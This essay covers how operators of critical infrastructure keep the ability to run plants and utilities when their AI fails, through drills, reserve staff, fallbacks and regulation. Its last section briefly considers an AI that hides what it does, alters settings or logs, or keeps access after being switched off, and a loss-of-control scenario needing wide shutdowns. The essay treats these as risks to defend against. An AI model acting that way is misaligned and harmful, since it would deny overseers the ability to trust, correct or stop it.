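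Losing AI is usually a smaller problem than losing all automation. If the AI that adjusts a chemical plant fails, the older controllers, alarms and automatic shutdowns may still work, so staff don't have to turn every valve by hand, but they do need to make the decisions the AI had been making. In 2025 and 2026, several organisations proposed ways to keep people able to make such decisions.

### Official advice, reserve workers and days without internet

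The most detailed official advice is CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the American and Australian cyber security agencies published in December 2025 with partners in five other countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Their advice to infrastructure companies includes the following:

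- Set limits for safety and performance, and return to a system without AI when the AI's output falls outside them.
- Make sure every process that uses AI can go back to ordinary automation or manual operation.
- Keep control over when to turn AI features off, and write this into contracts with suppliers.
- Ask suppliers whether their products can run on site without a constant internet connection.
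- Add AI failures, and ways to bypass the AI, to emergency procedures.

The agencies also think that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. This advice is sound but voluntary, and a company could follow most of it on paper by installing a switch to manual control that nobody has ever used.

In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) want companies and governments to act before changing course becomes too expensive. They compare AI with the internet, which utilities adopted in the 1990s and have struggled to secure ever since. They point out that power, water and telecoms companies increasingly need AI, while AI needs power, water and telecoms. This circular dependency resembles the one that delayed Facebook's engineers in 2021. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able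 to step in. In a separate column, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems on which AI depends.

The argument about timing is strongest for skills, which are easier to keep than to rebuild. It is weaker for technical rules, since a rule that fits the AI of 2026 may not fit the systems companies install in 2029.

In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) worries that workers may disappear before AI can replace them. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and ten years later that advice looks premature. If students and employers expect a job to vanish, students won't pay to learn it and employers will stop teaching it. Price, who works at the research institute RAND, therefore wants state and federal governments to support training, skill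 retention and the preservation of knowledge in essential jobs. Price models the proposal on a reserve force and cites the search for retired COBOL programmers in 2020 as a warning.

A shared reserve of experts would work well for skills that many sites need, such as switching high-voltage lines, but less well for knowledge of a single plant, such as which gauge sticks. The reserve could also be too small. Suppose 40 plants each need six extra people to run without AI. A reserve of 30 is enough if five plants lose their AI at once, but if all 40 use the same AI supplier and it fails, they need 240 people.

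In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group whose members include companies that sell industrial security, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. The coalition had held four discussions with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and security. It argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of American policy on AI security. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), it wants stricter requirements for secure design, protection for old equipment that nobody can update, and more money for poorer operators. These measures would prevent some failures, but they would not teach anyone to run a plant without its AI.

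The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a hundred-day project that began in September, focuses on small operators. It covers those of the American government's 55 critical functions that the institute judged to matter most directly to life and safety, including electricity, water, medical care, food and rail transport. Many providers, such as rural water utilities, have little money for security and are unlikely to install AI defences. The project's organisers suggest that such a utility might disconnect equipment it can't protect. They also suggest a "Day Without Internet", a drill in which staff manage without their usual connections. The institute plans to present its findings on 9 December 2026, according to its announcement of *100 Days Later* (2026).

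The day without internet is the closest of these proposals to an AI-off drill, in which staff run a service with its AI tools switched off. It would cut off any AI in a distant data centre, but not a model on the utility's own machines. It is also cheap, and a small utility could learn from it which of its pumps and alarms need a connection.

### Proving that a plant can run for 72 hours without AI

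A stricter proposal, from people who work on AI safety, would require a plant to show it can run for 72 hours without AI. The plant would have to settle four things in advance.

Some triggers for switching off the AI concern the AI itself, such as missing sensor data or settings that swing back and forth after it makes a change. Others concern the plant, such as pressure approaching the level for an automatic shutdown. Operators could also use their own judgement, for instance when the AI's advice contradicts what they see and hear. Any trigger would either limit the AI to giving advice or switch it off completely.

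Sensitive triggers will cause false alarms, which reduce efficiency somewhat. But each false alarm also gives operators a little practice, so a plant can tolerate more of them than it could if switching the AI off were dangerous.

The proposal also requires the plant to let the operator at the controls switch the AI off without waiting for approval from a distant AI team. The shift supervisor decides how long it stays off and whether to shut the unit down. Security staff investigate but cannot veto an urgent safety decision. This arrangement is sensible because a fault may spread within minutes, but managers must not punish operators for false alarms, or operators will hesitate the next time.

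The next step is to set a time limit for staff to reach safe manual control, such as 30 minutes to get the unit stable within set limits. Automatic shutdown systems can act in seconds, but people first have to work out the plant's condition and recall its normal settings, and only a timed exercise shows how long that takes.

Finally, the plant needs rules for bringing the AI back. Engineers would find the root cause, check the data and the model, and formally approve any changes. The AI would then return as an adviser. Staff would keep running the unit and compare the AI's recommendations with their own decisions, which would show whether it was working again and give them some practice at disagreeing with it.

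The proposal's example is a high-pressure distillation column that has used AI for three years. The AI starts pushing the column too hard, so the operators switch the AI off. They expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but need much longer, and one junior operator has never run it without the AI. The exercise is imagined, so it illustrates what a drill might uncover but not how often real plants have the problem.

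The choice of 72 hours is somewhat arbitrary. It is far longer than the AI outages of September 2026, which lasted less than four hours, and far shorter than the two months that Ukrainian distributors worked by hand. Its main advantage is that a plant with 12-hour shifts would have to complete six of them to pass, so the night and weekend crews would have to show their skills along with the best operators.

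The test also needs to define "run", because a plant could stay safe for three days by producing nothing. PCAST, the American president's council of science and technology advisers, recommended setting "minimum viable delivery objectives" for essential services. For a water utility, the minimum might be safe drinking water and enough pressure for fire hydrants. The utility could pass even if it used more electricity than usual, since it can return to normal efficiency once the AI is back.

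### Why a fallback has to be tested

A written procedure can stop working without anyone noticing, because the changes that break it do no harm while the AI runs the plant. For example, a supplier may move a button to a different screen, a contractor may replace a valve with one that turns the other way, or the only person who knows a password may leave.

Suppose each such change has a 2% chance of breaking the procedure. After 50 changes, the chance it still works is 0.98^50, or 36%. The table assumes 50 changes a year and a test that finds every break, which staff then repair. The last column gives the chance that the procedure works if an emergency comes at a random moment.

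| Time between tests | Works just before the next test | Works at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 96% |
| 3 months | 78% | 88% |
| 6 months | 60% | 79% |
| 1 year | 36% | 63% |
| 3 years | 5% | 31% |

How often to test depends on how quickly the system changes. A hydroelectric station with five relevant changes a year would have 15 between tests held three years apart, and its procedure would still have a 74% chance of working at the end of that period. A service whose supplier updates the AI every few weeks needs more frequent tests, because staff adapt their work to each new version.

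A tabletop exercise can reveal a missing telephone number or a disagreement about who is in charge, but it won't reveal a seized valve. A drill also has to involve people who would be on duty in a real failure. If a company always sends its two most experienced operators, it learns only that those two can still do the job.

### What existing rules require

Power, finance and aviation all have rules about practising for failures. Every year, North American grid operators must train control-room staff to restore the grid after a blackout, and must test their backup control arrangements and run from them for at least two hours. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms in the European Union must test their plans for computer failures at least once a year and have a plan for leaving any outside supplier that supports a critical function. British banks must decide how much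 disruption to each important service would be intolerable, then test whether they could stay below that level in severe but plausible scenarios.

Aviation comes closest to requiring practice without automation. Since 2019, U.S. airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings.

None of these rules specifically requires a drill with the AI switched off. A bank could test for the loss of its AI supplier, but it could choose a flood at a data centre instead. A grid operator could pass its annual test with the same AI tools running in both control rooms. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override or stop high-risk AI systems, but not that they prove they can run the service afterwards.

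Regulators could add the loss of AI tools to these existing tests without writing a new law for each industry. For example, the grid operator could run its two-hour test with the AI tools off every other year. This would show whether staff could start working without the tools, though not whether they could keep going for three days.

In other industries, regulators have more basic work to do first. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition was still asking for minimum security standards for federal agencies' industrial equipment. Attackers had recently struck hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states, and many of the affected devices had a default password or none at all. A utility that has not changed its passwords is unlikely to manage a 72-hour drill, so it would make sense to start the drills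 with large operators whose failure would affect the most people.

### The cost of drills and spare staff

Drills can cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the reactor's cooling pumps if the plant lost outside electricity. Companies can reduce the danger by practising on a simulator first, testing one unit at a time, and scheduling drills for a season when demand is low. They can also keep the AI ready to take over again, although operators may then try less hard to solve problems themselves.

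Drills also cost money, so more of them are not always better. Suppose each drill costs $50,000, the AI fails badly once every ten years on average, and each such failure costs the company $5 million if the fallback doesn't work. Using the chances in the table above, the yearly cost of drills plus expected losses is about $360,000 with a drill every three years, $235,000 with one a year, $207,000 with two and $620,000 with twelve. Two drills a year is the cheapest of these four schedules, but the company should hold more if a failure could kill people or black out a city.

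Regular shifts without AI may be cheaper than special exercises. Even at the ENEOS chemical plant, where AI cut one tower's steam use by about 40%, running the tower by hand one day a month would add only about 2% to its yearly steam use, if operators did as well as they did before the AI was installed. These days would not prepare operators for unusual faults, but every operator would at least have controlled the two valves by hand.

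Idle staff are much more expensive. Keeping one extra operator on duty around the clock requires four people, or $400,000 a year if each costs $100,000. Companies can give these people other work, such as maintenance or checking the AI's decisions. Checking also keeps them familiar with the plant, provided they form their own view before they see the AI's.

Competition discourages all of this. Suppose one of two rival companies spends 1% of its revenue on drills and extra staff. Each year there is a 5% chance of a long AI failure, which would cost the unprepared company 30% of a year's revenue and the prepared one nothing. The unprepared company loses an average of 1.5% a year, so preparing is worth the 1%. But there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) of no such failure in ten years. Meanwhile, the unprepared company can charge lower prices, and its rival may go out of business before the preparations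 help.

Jackson (2026), also at RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even small advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge. The paper is mainly about competition between countries, for which the argument is more convincing than it is for companies. A country has many companies and will probably see some of them fail within a few years, while a single company may never benefit from being resilient. Customers also can't easily tell which suppliers could cope without AI.

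A rule that applies to every competitor removes the advantage of skipping drills. Regulators often set the prices that power and water monopolies charge, and they can let those companies recover the cost of drills from customers. In a competitive industry, insurers could charge less to companies that pass a drill. That would help only if somebody independent observed the drill, because a company that grades its own drill has an incentive to pass itself.

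### Whether a second AI would be a cheaper backup

Instead of paying people to practise, a company could buy a second AI as a backup. A second model costs little while idle and, unlike an operator, doesn't forget what it has learned or retire. Engineers can test it on thousands of simulated failures overnight, whereas an operator may take part in two drills a year.

In an open letter, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms also called for giving infrastructure operators advanced AI to defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) notes that the signatories committed no money. Better defences could make failures rarer, but a utility that depends on advanced AI for its defence could also lose that defence in an AI outage.

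A second model is a good backup when one supplier has an outage, but it offers little protection if both models run in the same data centre, make the same mistakes or fall under the same government order. Sharma and Pursiainen expect AI to do worst in situations unlike its training data, and want it to act only within limits that people have set.

People also do badly in unfamiliar emergencies, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. A fair comparison would set a second AI against the staff a company would have after years of relying on the first. If those staff never practise, the second AI may well handle such emergencies better. No published trial has compared how well the two run large infrastructure through a failure that is new to both.

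Buying a second AI also reduces the practice that people get. Suppose the main AI is down for 20 hours a year and a second one covers 18 of them. The operators then run the service for two hours instead of 20, and those two may be the hardest because both models have failed. A company with a very good AI backup therefore needs more scheduled drills than one without.

Ordinary automation is often a better choice for the first few hours after an AI system fails. An older controller that follows fixed rules can hold a plant steady, though less efficiently, while people decide what to do. It needs no connection to an AI supplier, but the company has to maintain it and include it in the tests.

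### Switching off AI that people no longer trust

People may also want to switch AI off while it is still working, for instance because they suspect that someone has tampered with it or that it is hiding what it does. If the danger isn't immediate, they can wait for a quiet hour and call in extra staff first, but in other ways a deliberate shutdown is harder than an outage.

Managers have to decide whether to switch off an AI without knowing for certain that it is dangerous. Suppose a company would lose $100 million if it left a dangerous AI running. If its staff are out of practice at working without the AI, switching it off costs $20 million in lost production, so doing so makes financial sense only if the chance of danger is above 20%. If drills reduce that cost to $2 million, the threshold drops to 2%. Drills are therefore useful even if the AI never breaks down, because they let managers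 act on a weaker warning.

Staff also can't rely on what the AI has left behind. It may have changed settings, written programs or kept the only log of its own actions. They need instruments and records that the AI could not alter, and saved copies from before the trouble began, though investigators may not know when that was. Staff also have to revoke the AI's access to the equipment, since a model that has stopped giving advice may still have a working password.

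One fallback is an older, weaker model that has a good record. A supplier could keep one ready and switch its customers over within minutes. This helps if the problem is only in the newest version. If the supplier trained both models in a similar way, the older one may have the same fault, so customers also need ordinary automation or people to fall back on.

A widespread shutdown could itself do great harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers incidents so serious that governments shut down computing or even electricity to contain an AI. Losing digital infrastructure could break supply chains, and losing power could stop life-support equipment. Gruetzemacher argues that weak preparation makes recovery slower, more expensive and less likely to succeed. The argument is theoretical, since no such shutdown has happened, but blackouts with ordinary causes support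 it.

Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery by its speed, but also by whether it leaves government functioning and keeps people's options for the future open. Speed can also be a misleading measure for a single company, because the fastest way to restore its service is to switch the same AI back on before investigators have found the cause.

The investigation could take weeks, so passing a 72-hour test would not be enough. Staff would need relief crews, and the company would have to put off work that depends on the AI, such as fine-tuning production. It should also decide beforehand who can approve putting the AI back in service, and choose someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the plant's output that month.
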